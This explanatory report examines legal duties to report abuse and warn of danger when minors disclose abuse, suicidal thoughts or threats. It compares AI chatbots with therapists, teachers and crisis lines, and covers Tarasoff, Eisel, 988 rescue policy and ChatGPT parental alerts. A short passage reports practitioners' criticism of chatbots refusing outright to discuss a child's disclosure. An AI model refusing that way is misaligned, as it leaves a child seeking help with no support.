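# Duties to warn and to report when minors disclose abuse, self-harm or danger to AI chatbots

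## What counts as a disclosure, and who can be told?

In child protection, a disclosure is a statement by a minor that reveals abuse, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or danger to someone else. Children have long made disclosures to teachers, therapists, doctors and the people who answer crisis lines, and laws or professional rules govern what those adults do next. Children now also make them to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The companies that run these chatbots mostly follow rules they wrote themselves.

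The rules for human professionals start from confidentiality, the obligation to keep private what a client reveals. Two legal duties limit it. The duty to report requires certain people, called mandated reporters, to tell the authorities about suspected child abuse, usually on reasonable suspicion, which is well short of proof. The duty to warn or protect requires a professional to act when a patient seriously threatens another person. California's Supreme Court first placed this duty on therapists in the 1970s, in the Tarasoff case.

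Laws that require professionals to report child abuse vary considerably from state to state, but *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of adolescent survivors of sexual assault, notes that they all apply whether or not the harmed person wants a report. The report usually goes to child protection services, or to police and prosecutors.

Professionals submitted 70.9% of abuse reports in the United States in 2023, according to the Child Welfare League of America. School staff alone submitted 21.1% of all reports, while friends, neighbors, relatives and other nonprofessionals submitted 14.8%. The system therefore relies heavily on children telling or showing something to an adult who has to act on it, and a child who tells only a chatbot has not reached any of those adults.

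### How many children confide in chatbots

Two surveys with different samples each found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. One was *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. The other was *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. In the Common Sense Media survey, the share was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15, and 77% at 16 and 17.

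Confiding is less common, and estimates vary with the question asked. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use any kind of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all children in the age range. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) asked a narrower question, and found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds, an estimated 8.2 million people, had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 18- to 21-year-olds did this more than the younger group, so the share among minors must be somewhat lower. A Pew Research Center survey, which the Institute for Family Studies cites in *How the AI Industry's Race to Dominance Has Harmed Children*, found that 12% of teens had gone to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

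None of these questions measures disclosures, because a child who complained about a bad grade counts the same as one who described a beating. Thorn's figures come closer. Among minors who had used a chatbot or companion, 31% had asked it for help or support with something scary or confusing that had happened to them, and 29% with something that had happened to someone else. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids' Response to Online Harm* (2026) reports that 27% of minors had experienced an online sexual interaction, and that 15% of those, or about 4% of everyone surveyed, had confided in a chatbot or sought its guidance afterwards. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15% of its weekly users of all ages, or some 1.2 million of 800 million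 people.

Most children still prefer to confide in people. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. But among those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, 16% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of those who rated it nine or ten. The children most likely to have something serious to disclose may well be overrepresented among those who tell a chatbot first.

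Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) lists the attractions of chatbots for young people as round-the-clock availability, the absence of judgment, a feeling of privacy, and not having to talk to an adult. RAND found that 63% of the young people who took mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it.

### Three disclosures in one conversation

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot in one conversation that her father hits her, that she has thought of ending her life, and that she wants to hurt a classmate. She has made three disclosures, and there is no single person who ought to hear all three.

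When she talks about her father, she is describing harm that someone else is doing to her. Counseling may help her bear it but will not stop it, and her father, who would normally help protect her, is the cause. She needs someone outside the family with the power to investigate and, if necessary, keep the two of them apart. In the United States, that is the local child protection agency.

Her thoughts of suicide call for someone who can stay with her, make her surroundings safer and get her into treatment, rather than for an investigation. In most families that means a parent, along with a clinician or a crisis counselor. How fast they must act depends on details she has not yet given. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of criteria for judging how chatbots respond to adolescents, distinguishes suicidal ideation from intent, preparation and attempt, and all of these from self-injury without suicidal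 intent. Having thought of ending her life is ideation. If she also has a plan for tonight, she is at imminent risk, meaning that she could die or be seriously injured so soon that waiting is unsafe.

The classmate's case is different because the person in danger is not in the conversation and doesn't know about it. Someone has to reach that child or the adults who can keep the two apart: the school, the classmate's parents, the police. The claim to privacy is also weaker, since secrecy would put someone else at risk. OpenAI's rules made a similar distinction. Tuquero reported that, as of December 2025, the company sent conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers and might notify police of an imminent physical threat, but did not refer self-harm cases to police, citing users' privacy.

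The industry's safety categories cover these three disclosures unevenly. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of categories that developers and researchers use to sort harmful material. Of the 144 categories whose definitions they could code, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own condition or the effect on the user. None described harm that another person was inflicting on the child, so the published definitions do not mark a girl's message that her father hits her as needing its own response. Child abuse appears often in these lists, but as something a model must not depict or assist. Coverage of self-harm is slightly better, since OpenAI's moderation categories include a user's own risk of it. The audit covers only published definitions, and a company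 may well have internal categories that it does not publish.

Real disclosures are also rarely as plain as hers. Egal and Taskin open with a child who wants help with a school assignment on volcanoes and lets slip that her arm is sore and that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over her mistakes. Decades of research on child abuse have found that children attribute the story to a friend, ask whether something is normal, or disclose abuse and then take it back. Some do not know that they are disclosing anything. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed social workers, therapists and other practitioners a test message that discloses possible abuse only through two ages, as a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. Conversely, many children write that their father yelled at them, and most of them are not disclosing abuse.

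### Five responses, from least to most intrusive

Whoever receives a disclosure can respond in several ways. In rising order of intrusion into the child's privacy and the family's life, they are:

1. A supportive reply, which acknowledges what she wrote and invites her to say more. Nobody outside the conversation learns anything.
2. A crisis referral, which directs her to a crisis line or a professional. Still nobody else learns anything unless she makes the call.
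3. A parental alert, a message from the company to a linked parent about a possible danger in the child's chats.
4. A report to child protection, which brings in a government agency with the power to investigate the family.
5. A police referral, in which the company decides to pass her information to law enforcement.

Crisis lines can also use active rescue, which means sending emergency services to a person without their agreement. It belongs near the top of the list, although its purpose is medical.

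Refusing to discuss the subject is not on the list because it gives the child no support. The 19 practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed strongly criticized such refusals. One warned that a child who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on, and who finally asks for support, will take a refusal as confirmation. The practitioners preferred replies that showed empathy, asked clarifying questions and left room for the child to go on. Egal and Taskin describe much the same approach as standard in child interviewing, where the listener follows a partial disclosure with an open question that does not suggest an answer.

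A crisis referral is easy to get wrong. One practitioner thought that the girl with the 33-year-old partner would never call a number labeled as a sexual assault line, because she does not think of herself as a victim. The same practitioner warned against telling children that school staff are mandated reporters, which is true but would probably frighten a child out of asking for help. Chatbots often give no referral. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, only 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had ever given them information about where to get mental health support, though not all of the children asked about this needed it.

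From the third step up, the child loses control over who knows. Children anticipate this, and it can deter them from disclosing even when the response would be right. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of psychotherapy law in several countries, cites American studies in which knowing about a duty to report made people less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse. Thorn asked minors why they had told nobody about an online sexual interaction. The most common reason was embarrassment and fear of judgment, at 45%, but 32% worried about getting in trouble with their family and 13% about the police getting involved. The group had fewer than 100 children, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is believable that trouble with family was a much more common worry than police involvement.

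Reporting her father to child protection would start an inquiry that might end with no finding. American agencies received 4,087,496 referrals in 2024 and accepted about half of them for a response, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). They identified 532,228 children as victims.

### When the parent is the danger

The list is ordered by how intrusive each response is, not by how dangerous it is for the child. If a parent is the abuser, a parental alert can be more dangerous than a call to the authorities, even though it seems milder.

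CWLA's figures for 2024 show that parents made up 76.3% of the perpetrators of child maltreatment. But neglect accounted for 65.4% of the maltreatment, and neglect is almost by definition a failure by whoever looks after the child, so the parents' share of beatings or sexual abuse could be different. Agencies found 7.2 victims per 1,000 children, and even allowing for unreported abuse, most parents who receive an alert about suicidal thoughts are frightened and want to help. However, abuse makes suicidal thoughts more likely, so abusive parents will be more common among recipients than among parents in general.

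The 14-year-old's case shows how alerting a parent can go wrong. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT sends alerts to a linked parent by email, text message or push notification. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violent activity and, since August 2026, eating disorders, but abuse is not listed. Her remark about her father would therefore not trigger an alert, but her remark about ending her life could. If the linked parent is her father, he learns that she has been confiding in ChatGPT and has reason to find out what else she said. He can take her phone away, punish her or press her to retract what she said, and no one outside the family has been told. Alerting her mother instead is better only if her mother is able and willing to act without telling him.

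Common Sense Media's testers created a character much like her, a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father. In one test message, the character feared being killed by the father if ChatGPT contacted him. Egal and Taskin argue that messaging a parent is not a neutral step if that parent might be the one hurting the child. Practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study saw the same problem in ordinary advice. Telling a hungry child to talk to a parent assumes that the parent is trustworthy, and one practitioner objected that the food may be missing because of that parent's addiction.

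Dropping parental alerts altogether would be a poor answer, since many suicidal children would then have nobody at home who knows they are at risk. A school counselor would ask the girl who else lives with her and which adult she trusts before choosing whom to call, whereas an automatic alert can go only to the parent who linked the account. A police referral over the classmate has a similar problem, because officers who come to the house about a 14-year-old's threat will probably speak to her parents first.

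## What must therapists and teachers do when a child discloses abuse or danger?

A therapist or teacher who heard the same 14-year-old would have to follow a different set of rules for each of her three disclosures. State legislatures wrote the rules on reporting child abuse, and a professional who ignores them usually commits a crime. The rules on threats to other people and on suicide came largely from lawsuits by parents who had lost a daughter, and a professional who breaks them is more likely to be sued than prosecuted.

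### The duty to report abuse

Federal law influences reporting duties mainly through funding. Under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), a state that accepts the act's child protection grants must have a mandatory reporting law. The Administration for Children and Families' *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements*, part of a federal policy manual, lists other conditions, including immunity for people who report in good faith and procedures for screening reports immediately and investigating them promptly. Each state decides who must report, how soon and on what grounds.

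The Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal survey of state laws as of May 2023, found that about 46 states list the professions that must report. Health care workers are listed in 46 states, school staff in 44, social workers in 41, police officers in 40, and counselors and therapists in 38. Twelve states also list commercial film processors and six list computer technicians, who may come across images of abuse in their work. States also expand these lists. California's Assembly Bill No. 653 (2025) dealt with talent agents, managers and coaches. According to the law firm AALRR's *SB 848 Amends and Expands Mandated Reporter Definition and Training Requirements*, the state's list has also covered school volunteers, board members and contractors who work with pupils since January 2026.

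About 17 states, including Texas and Tennessee, require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. In the other states, an ordinary person may report but does not have to. Thirteen of the 17 also list specific professions that must report, while Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming list none. Every state whose list omits therapists or school staff is among the 17, so therapists and teachers must report in all 50 states.

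States word the threshold differently, but a professional must typically report when she suspects, or has reason to believe, that someone has abused or neglected a child. Under California's Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act, as reproduced in the Bad Samaritan Laws Database, a suspicion is reasonable if the facts could lead a reasonable person in the same position, drawing where appropriate on training and experience, to suspect abuse. The reporter does not need certainty or a medical sign such as a bruise. A girl's statement that her father hits her would very probably be enough. A complaint that he yells at her probably would not, although a teacher who has also seen her flinch when he collects her from school might reasonably suspect more. The duty covers only what professionals learn at work. A California teacher who hears at a neighborhood barbecue that a child was beaten may report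 it but does not have to.

A mandated reporter in California must telephone the police or the county's welfare or probation department immediately, or as soon as is practicable, and follow up in writing within 36 hours. Under the state's reporting act, the 36 hours start when the reporter receives the information. In a letter, the California Department of Child Support Services (2024) instead counts them from the phone call, a small difference that matters only if the reporter delayed the call.

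In California the duty is also personal, so a teacher does not meet it by telling her principal. A principal who tries to stop her from reporting can be jailed for up to six months. The Children's Bureau counted nine other states in which a staff member instead tells the head of the institution, who must then make the report or have a designee make it.

A California professional who fails to report commits a misdemeanor and risks up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. If the failure is willful and the abuse results in death or great bodily injury, the maximum rises to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. A professional who reports in good faith has immunity even if the report is wrong. States must provide this immunity as a condition of CAPTA funding, and a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Federal immunity*, covers good-faith reporters directly. Professionals in doubt therefore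 have a strong personal reason to report, and critics blame this imbalance for much over-reporting.

Confidentiality seldom excuses a failure to report, because most states restrict the privilege that normally protects confidential communications. They most often deny it to doctors and spouses and most often preserve it for attorneys. Many also preserve it for clergy, usually only for what they hear in confession.

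The agency screens the call and, if it accepts the report, assesses whether the child is safe and investigates. Under California's act, a county welfare department must also pass nearly every known or suspected case to the police and the district attorney immediately, and the police must tell the county about abuse by anyone responsible for the child's welfare. A teacher's report to social workers will therefore usually reach the police as well. Statutes in 44 states specifically protect the reporter's identity from the alleged abuser, but the abuser may still guess who reported if an investigator arrives the day after the child saw her therapist.

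### England's new duty

According to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward* (Family Law, 2026), England so far has no statute that generally obliges people to report abuse, but official guidance asks anyone with concerns about a child's welfare to consider a referral.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, 2026, will change that for sexual abuse. *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), by the children's charity NSPCC, says people in key roles with responsibility for children will have to report sexual abuse when they become aware of it. The act also makes it an offense to try to prevent someone from reporting. Waltham Forest Council's *Mandatory Reporting Child Sexual Abuse*, a summary of the bill for local staff, lists the roles as early years practitioners, teachers, social workers, healthcare professionals and volunteers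 who work with children.

None of them has the duty yet. In its June 2026 parliamentary answer *Offences against Children*, the Home Office expected the duty to start at least 12 months after the act became law, so no earlier than the end of April 2027. Even then, a teacher in England who learned that the 14-year-old's father hits her would have no duty to report it under this act, because the abuse is not sexual.

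### Danger to someone else

The duty to protect a third person comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a case about a killing in Berkeley. The Supreme Court of California decided the case before any trial, so the facts below are what the victim's parents alleged.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. With the agreement of two colleagues, Moore decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and he wrote to the campus police asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the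 letter and ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on October 27, shortly after her return.

The trial court dismissed the parents' lawsuit, but California's Supreme Court revived it in 1974 and, after rehearing the case, again in 1976. The first opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, described a duty to warn. The second described a broader duty to protect. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or people likely to tell the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step. The ruling allowed the parents to pursue their claim but did not find that the therapists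 had been negligent.

People ordinarily have no legal duty to control what others do or to warn those whom others endanger. Courts make an exception for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The court held that treating a patient creates such a relationship, and cited earlier cases in which doctors were liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The campus police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, even though they had detained him and received Moore's letter.

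The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. The association argued that therapists' predictions were wrong more often than right, mostly because they predicted violence that never happened. The majority answered that therapists needed only to use ordinary professional skill, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. That answer is easier to accept when the therapist predicted the killing, as in Tarasoff, than when he merely should have. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue over a prediction that Moore had actually made, but he would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for doing so.

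The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them if they could not count on secrecy. The court accepted that patients carry out few of the threats they express, and said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats and should be discreet when they must. But it concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

California's legislature later moved toward Mosk's position. *Cal. Civil Code § 43.92* (2026), which dates from 1985, shields a psychotherapist from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect people from it, unless the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Missing the warning signs is no longer enough. Together with the special relationship from *Tarasoff*, this gives the main elements of the duty:

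- The person who hears the threat must be treating the patient. A friend or a passer-by who hears the same words has no such duty.
- The threat must be serious and must concern physical violence. Anger at a classmate, or a wish that something bad would happen to him, would not normally qualify.
- The therapist must be able to identify the victim with reasonable effort, though the patient need not give a name.

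The patient does not have to tell the therapist about the threat in person. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a California appeals court held that a message from a close family member could count, rejecting a trial judge's view that the threat could come only from "the patient himself".

Warning is only one way to meet the duty, and lawmakers have had to clarify this repeatedly. According to *Back to the Past in California*, an article on the history of section 43.92, the statute was meant to make warning one of several routes to immunity, but its text referred to a duty to "warn and protect." The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) reproduces the bill that removed the reference to warning, effective January 2013, and was intended to leave courts' interpretation of the section unchanged. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, notes that therapists satisfy the duty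 by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and law enforcement. Other steps may protect the victim just as well, but a therapist who worries about being sued has an incentive to notify both.

California also has a separate rule that leaves less to therapists' judgment. CAMFT, the state's association of marriage and family therapists, explains in *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* that a licensed psychotherapist must give local police a patient's identity within 24 hours if the patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable victim. The rule is part of the state's firearms laws and is meant to keep guns away from the patient.

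By Lior's count, 29 states have a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 have a permissive one, under which a therapist may disclose a threat but need not, and four have not recognized any such duty. Ten of the states that recognize the duty base it on court decisions instead of a statute. A therapist who moves her practice to another state may no longer have a duty to protect a classmate her patient has threatened, but she must still report an abusive father in every state.

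### Why suicide follows other rules

Tammy Bellah died by suicide in April 1973, while she was an outpatient of Daniel Greenson, a psychiatrist in Berkeley. Greenson had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and had recorded this in his notes. Her parents, who were spending the academic year in New Jersey, sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to tell them how serious her condition was.

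In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal distinguished a psychiatrist's duty to care for a suicidal patient from a duty to warn her parents. A psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide owes her reasonable care, even outside a hospital. Only a trial could have established whether Greenson had provided that care, and the parents had sued too late to get one. But *Tarasoff* did not require him to tell them that she was suicidal. The court read that decision as requiring therapists to break a confidence only to avert danger to others, and thought that a duty to reveal patients' suicidal feelings could well inhibit treatment.

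The distinction makes some sense. Tatiana Tarasoff could not know about the danger unless somebody told her, whereas a suicidal patient already knows, and her treatment depends on her willingness to keep talking. The distinction is less convincing for a young child, because her parents control most of what could keep her safe at home.

Bellah's parents lost their claim that the therapist had a duty to tell them, but therapists don't have to keep silent. The exception in California's Evidence Code on which the *Tarasoff* court relied covers patients who are dangerous to themselves as well as to others. The law requires sensible care, and CAMFT tells its members that no list of steps suits every suicidal client. A therapist might see the patient more often, work out a safety plan with her, arrange hospital care or involve the family. In *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), the California Court of Appeal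 confirmed that psychiatrists owe this duty of care to suicidal outpatients too.

At the first session, therapists commonly tell the child and her parents that most of what she says will stay private, but that the therapist will act if she is in danger. California allows a child of 12 or older to consent to outpatient counseling herself if the therapist considers her mature enough. The therapist must then involve a parent unless, after consulting the child, the therapist decides this would be inappropriate, for example because her father is violent.

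Suicidal thoughts alone do not normally require a report to child protection, since they do not show that anyone has abused the child. They can still justify one. Under California Penal Code section 11166.05, a mandated reporter may report that a child is at substantial risk of serious emotional damage, signs of which include severe depression and aggressive behavior toward herself.

### Schools and suicidal students

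Schools can face a stricter rule about telling parents. In 1988 Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old middle school student in Maryland, told friends that she intended to kill herself. Some of them told their school counselor, who told Nicole's counselor. The two counselors questioned Nicole, who denied saying it, and neither contacted her parents. Soon afterwards, on a school holiday, she died in a park some distance from the school in what appeared to be a murder-suicide pact with a girl from another school.

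Her father sued, and in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), the Supreme Court of Maryland held that school counselors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide when they are on notice of a student's suicidal intent. The court also held that a jury could find that those means included warning the father. According to Education Week (1994), no court had previously found that school counselors had such a duty.

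The Maryland judges weighed several factors from *Tarasoff*, including how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy the burden of preventing it would be. The harm was total and irreversible, and trying to prevent it would have taken only a telephone call. Nicole's denial was not decisive, because adolescents are more likely to tell a friend about suicidal thoughts than to tell a counselor. The counselors also could not rely on confidentiality, because the school's own policy ruled it out in cases involving suicide.

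The father argued that he could have used his parental authority to protect Nicole if he had known. The court noted that the counselors apparently knew of nothing in his relationship with her that would have made a warning unreasonable. The outcome could therefore differ if a counselor knew of a reason not to warn a parent, such as violence at home.

*Eisel* binds only Maryland, and courts elsewhere have often declined to go as far. In *Jain v. State of Iowa*, as described by the law firm Carr Maloney (2019), Iowa's Supreme Court found no special relationship that required a university to prevent a student's suicide, even though the university had an unwritten policy of contacting parents after an attempt. University students are mostly adults, which weakens the comparison. In 1988, California's Supreme Court refused to impose a duty on pastors whose parishioner had killed himself. The ruling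 covered church counselors and other non-professional counselors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*.

School practice is often stricter than the case law. The American School Counselor Association article *Suicide and Child Abuse Reporting* argues that counselors should have no more discretion over calling a suicidal student's parents than over reporting abuse, and that waiting for certainty is dangerous. Under the Maryland State Department of Education's *General suicide intervention guidelines for schools*, staff supervise the student and notify a parent before assessing how severe the risk is. This order is sensible for most families because it prevents a hurried or overconfident assessment from leaving parents uninformed.

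### What a school may share about a threat

Teachers sometimes hesitate to pass on what they know because of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA, the federal law on student records. A school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses information from a minor's education records to outsiders. But in an emergency, if the school concludes that there is an articulable and significant threat to the health or safety of the student or anyone else, it may disclose information from the student's records to anyone who needs it to protect them. That can include the police, a hospital or the parents of a threatened classmate. The school must then note in the student's record what the threat was and who received the information.

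The FERPA exception allows schools to share information but does not require them to. Schools often do not need the exception, because FERPA protects records, not a teacher's own knowledge. For example, a teacher who hears a girl threaten a classmate in the corridor can report the threat to the principal or the police without disclosing any record.

Many schools pass such threats to a threat assessment team, which typically includes an administrator, a counselor or psychologist, and a police officer. To find out whether the student actually poses a danger, the team talks to her and to witnesses and asks whether she has chosen a target, made a plan or taken any step toward carrying it out. Under a widely used model from the University of Virginia, a remark made in anger that the student soon takes back is a transient threat, and an apology or some counseling may resolve it. If the intent to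 harm persists, the threat is substantive, and the school warns the intended victim and the victim's parents and takes precautions. Many more students make threats than carry them out, so calling the police about every threat would mostly mean reporting children who were not going to hurt anyone.

### The 14-year-old in a therapist's office and in a classroom

Suppose the girl lives in California and tells her therapist all three things. The therapist must report the father's violence immediately, but she has much more discretion over how to respond to the suicidal thoughts. She would ask whether the girl has a plan, how soon she might act on it and who else is at home, and then choose steps based on the answers. If an adult needs to stay with the girl tonight, the therapist can call the mother or an aunt rather than the father.

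Wanting to hurt a classmate is not yet a serious threat of physical violence, so the therapist would first have to find out what the girl means. If her answers reveal a serious threat, not having the classmate's name may not matter much. "The boy who sits behind me in math" is probably easier to trace than the girl in Brazil whom Poddar threatened. The therapist would then have reason to warn the boy's parents and would have to notify the police within 24 hours.

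If the girl confides in her teacher instead, the teacher has the same duty to report the father, with the same deadline, and cannot delegate the report to the school counselor. The school does expect her to refer the girl's suicidal thoughts to others. Nicole Eisel's school had instructed its staff to notify a counselor and an administrator immediately and not to leave the student alone. A group would then decide whether to contact the parents. The teacher does not have to judge how serious the risk is, but she has little control over whether someone calls the girl's home.

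The teacher's position differs most from the therapist's over the classmate. She is not a psychotherapist, so neither *Tarasoff* nor section 43.92 applies to her. But her school is responsible for the classmate as well as for the girl, and the *Eisel* court recognized that a school must take reasonable care to protect its pupils from harm. *Tarasoff* also allowed for a duty that arises from a relationship with the potential victim. A school has such a relationship with the classmate, though a therapist usually would not. The school therefore has good reason to look into remarks that are too vague to oblige a therapist to act.

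These duties can conflict, and the girl's safety may depend on which call comes first. If a counselor follows the usual routine and phones the father about the suicidal thoughts before anyone has reported his violence, he has the same chance to silence her as he would after a parental alert. It is safer to report him first, ask the agency who should contact the family, and keep the girl with an adult in the meantime. California's rule that abuse must be reported immediately fits this order well, but general instructions to notify a parent contain no warning that another call may need to come first.

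## When do crisis lines break confidentiality?

Crisis lines are more like chatbots than any other human service that hears disclosures. The child and the counselor communicate remotely, often by text, and the counselor may never learn the child's name. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a federally funded network of more than 200 American centers, has received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). In *Annual Trends*, the nonprofit Crisis Text Line reports more than 1.5 million contacts in 2025 and lists suicide as the issue that under-18s discussed most. New laws on companion chatbots also require operators to refer suicidal users to services like these.

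Crisis lines promise confidentiality, but most make exceptions. They disagree about how much danger justifies an exception and how much say the child should have.

### How 988 decides to send help

All centers in the network must follow 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Together with its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, it sets out these steps:

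1. The counselor asks everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counselor assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability of acting on it and the "buffers" that help keep her alive. If she has already harmed herself, the counselor finds out whether a suicide attempt is in progress.
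3. The counselor judges whether she is at imminent risk.
4. If she is, the counselor tries to win her cooperation and looks for the least invasive step that would keep her safe. A relative might stay with her, or a mobile team of mental health workers might visit. She may also agree to an ambulance.
5. If she will not or cannot do anything to secure her own safety, or an attempt is already in progress, the counselor must request emergency services with or without her consent.

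The last step is active rescue, which 988 renamed "involuntary emergency service intervention" in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatry, that the revised policy was "not that different" in practice.

Counselors must be able to reach a supervisor at any hour, and ideally they get approval before requesting a dispatch. The center then has to check that responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, preferably within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

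Crisis lines made rescue a firm obligation because counselors had been sending help too rarely. When Mishara and colleagues monitored calls to crisis centers in 2003 and 2004, counselors sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress (18%). That finding led to the network's guidelines on imminent risk, according to *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the nonprofit that administers 988. In a 2012 study of eight centers, the figure was 76.8%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because researchers listened to the earlier calls themselves but relied on counselors' own forms for the later ones.

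The word "imminent" is the policy's weak point. Drapeau concedes that the policy does not define how short the time frame must be, and that two counselors may judge the same caller differently. The white paper also cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued that predictions of imminent suicide are illusory because suicide risk can change from minute to minute.

### How responders find someone

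Counselors at 988 cannot track a caller's exact location, CBS News reported. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the network has used callers' approximate location since September 2024 to connect them to a nearby center, but it still routes texts by area code and online chats by the zip code the person enters. So a girl who moved from Ohio to California and kept her phone number could text 988 and reach a counselor in Ohio. The large wireless carriers must supply location data with texts by April 2027.

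Routing data of this kind shows only the general area a person is in. To send help, a counselor must get an address from the person or have a 911 center locate them. Crisis Text Line says its supervisors give a local 911 center the texter's phone number and carrier, and the center then follows its own procedures for locating people. In the main set of 988 data that Drapeau analyzed, responders could not find the person in about one in seven dispatches.

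### How often it happens

That data covers 1,968,317 calls that 988 and its predecessor answered between October 2019 and September 2023. Counselors sent emergency services in 38,759 cases, or 2.0%. This total includes callers who agreed, callers who did not, and callers whom nobody could find. Counselors recorded 16,402 dispatches as involuntary, or 0.8% of answered calls. GAO counted about 460,000 calls in September 2025, and centers answered about 90% of them. If the earlier rates still hold, counselors sent emergency services about 8,000 times that month, about 3,500 of them without the caller's agreement.

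These estimates are loose. Centers chose whether to report, and only 20 were still doing so at the end of the period. The data omits texts and chats and gives no separate rate for minors. In another set of figures, from 2021, the ages of about half the callers were unknown. Dispatch rates also varied widely between centers in 2007, ranging from 0.5% of calls at one center to 8.5% at another. Some of that gap may reflect differences in callers, but a caller's chance of a police visit probably depended partly on who answered.

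Crisis Text Line requests emergency services at a similar rate. Its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) put 3% of conversations at imminent risk, defined as suicidal thoughts with a plan, access to means and an imminent time frame. Counselors calmed 69% of those crises during the conversation and requested emergency services in the rest, or just under 1% of all conversations. Older figures vary. A post by Crisis Text Line (2020) implied a rate of about 0.4%, or 28 active rescues a day, while its report *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020) put the rate at just under 1%.

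### An algorithm that orders the queue

Crisis Text Line already uses software to detect danger in what people write. An automated message asks each new texter what the crisis is, and an algorithm ranks the replies by risk. Texters who indicate a high risk of suicide reach a counselor in less than a minute on average, while others usually wait up to five minutes. Experience Magazine reported that a crying-face emoji was four times more likely than the word "suicide" to appear in conversations that led to an active rescue.

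The algorithm only sets the order in which texters are answered. A trained volunteer then talks to the texter, and a staff supervisor decides whether to call 911. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a child as high risk, other people wait a little longer and the volunteer soon discovers the mistake. If it misses a child in danger, she waits longer but still reaches someone who will ask about suicide. These errors would do much more harm if the algorithm's output went straight to a parent or the police.

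### Reporting abuse to an anonymous service

Whether a crisis counselor must report abuse depends partly on state law. Crisis Text Line trains all its counselors, including volunteers, to tell a child who discloses abuse that they are mandated reporters. The counselors also explain that they must report the abuse if they have enough identifying information, such as a name and address. Under the organization's *Privacy Policy*, the child may decline to give this information.

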